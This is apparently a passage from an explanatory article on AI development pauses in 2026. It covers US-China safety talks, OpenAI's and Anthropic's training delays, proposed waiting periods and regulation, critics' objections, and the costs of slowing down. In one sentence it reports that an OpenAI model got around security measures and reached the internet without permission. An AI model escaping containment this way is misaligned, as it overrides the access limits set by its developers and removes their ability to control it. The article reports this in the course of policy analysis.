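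An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel does not limit what either country builds. Ahead of another meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, due in November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

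### How much did the pauses cost?

Two companies went beyond statements and delayed training. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It said no incident had prompted the delay. It also held back the general release of some models and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow.

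*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but about a sixth of a nine-month lead over a Chinese one.

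The real sacrifice was probably smaller. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so some of the work for the next model could go on. Anthropic also has a selfish reason to improve its security, because a competitor that stole the model would gain much of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI likewise had reason to stop training a system it could not contain. Even so, both companies accepted a delay while others kept releasing models, which would be unexpected if competition simply forced every firm to move as fast as it could.

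Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable, though safety work can begin at once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models and to let a qualified agency extend it.

How much progress is lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If it makes research 10% faster than the old model does, a 14-day wait loses about a day and a half of progress at the old speed. If it makes research 50% faster, the same wait loses 7 days, and a 90-day wait loses 45. Such a rule would slow research only a little while AI contributes little to its own development, but much more if the feedback loop becomes strong. Companies would then have the most to gain by breaking the rule, which is a good argument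 for making it law before that happens.

### What binds a company that wants to go faster?

Some limits on AI are already compulsory, but they restrict access rather than the pace of development. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order did not limit how fast Anthropic could build better models. Diario TI reports that new American rules on remote access to chips led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia. These rules may slow rivals abroad, but they do not slow American companies.

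California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Disclosure may embarrass a careless company, but a company can disclose a risk and go ahead anyway. Thezvi doubts that even compulsory risk reports would have much effect, because a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little.

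No law or treaty described here stops a company or a state from training a more capable model as soon as it can. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company can end them, as it ended its earlier pledge. He accepts that self-regulation is not enough, since one company that refuses to regulate itself could endanger everyone. His proposed law would apply only to the leading developers and let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release.

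Critics disagree about whether he means it. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thinks Anthropic is lobbying for minimal supervision, whatever Amodei writes. The company's draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas his November essay proposed letting states set stricter rules in most areas. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objects for the opposite reason. He calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use regulation against competitors. The exemption for smaller developers only partly addresses this objection, because a new company would face the full burden just as it began to catch up.

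### The costs of slowing down

Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. If a slowdown delayed them by one year, a million people would die who could have lived. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced by more than one in 8,000 the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion of them.

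Even if caution sacrifices as little as that calculation suggests, a delay does not reduce the danger by itself. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two would be much more useful. But if careful companies waited while careless ones caught up, the delay could increase the danger. He therefore wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement, although the restrictions give China less reason to cooperate.

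Past restraint was not always wise. Countries that avoided nuclear power often burned more coal instead, and earlier challenge trials might have made Covid vaccines available sooner. An authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could also abuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

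The pauses of 2026 were also meant to prevent theft, misuse and loss of control, not unemployment or the loss of political influence. A waiting period does not directly help a clerk whose employer replaces her with a model already on sale. It could help her indirectly if governments use the extra time to reform taxes and benefits while they still depend on people like her for revenue.
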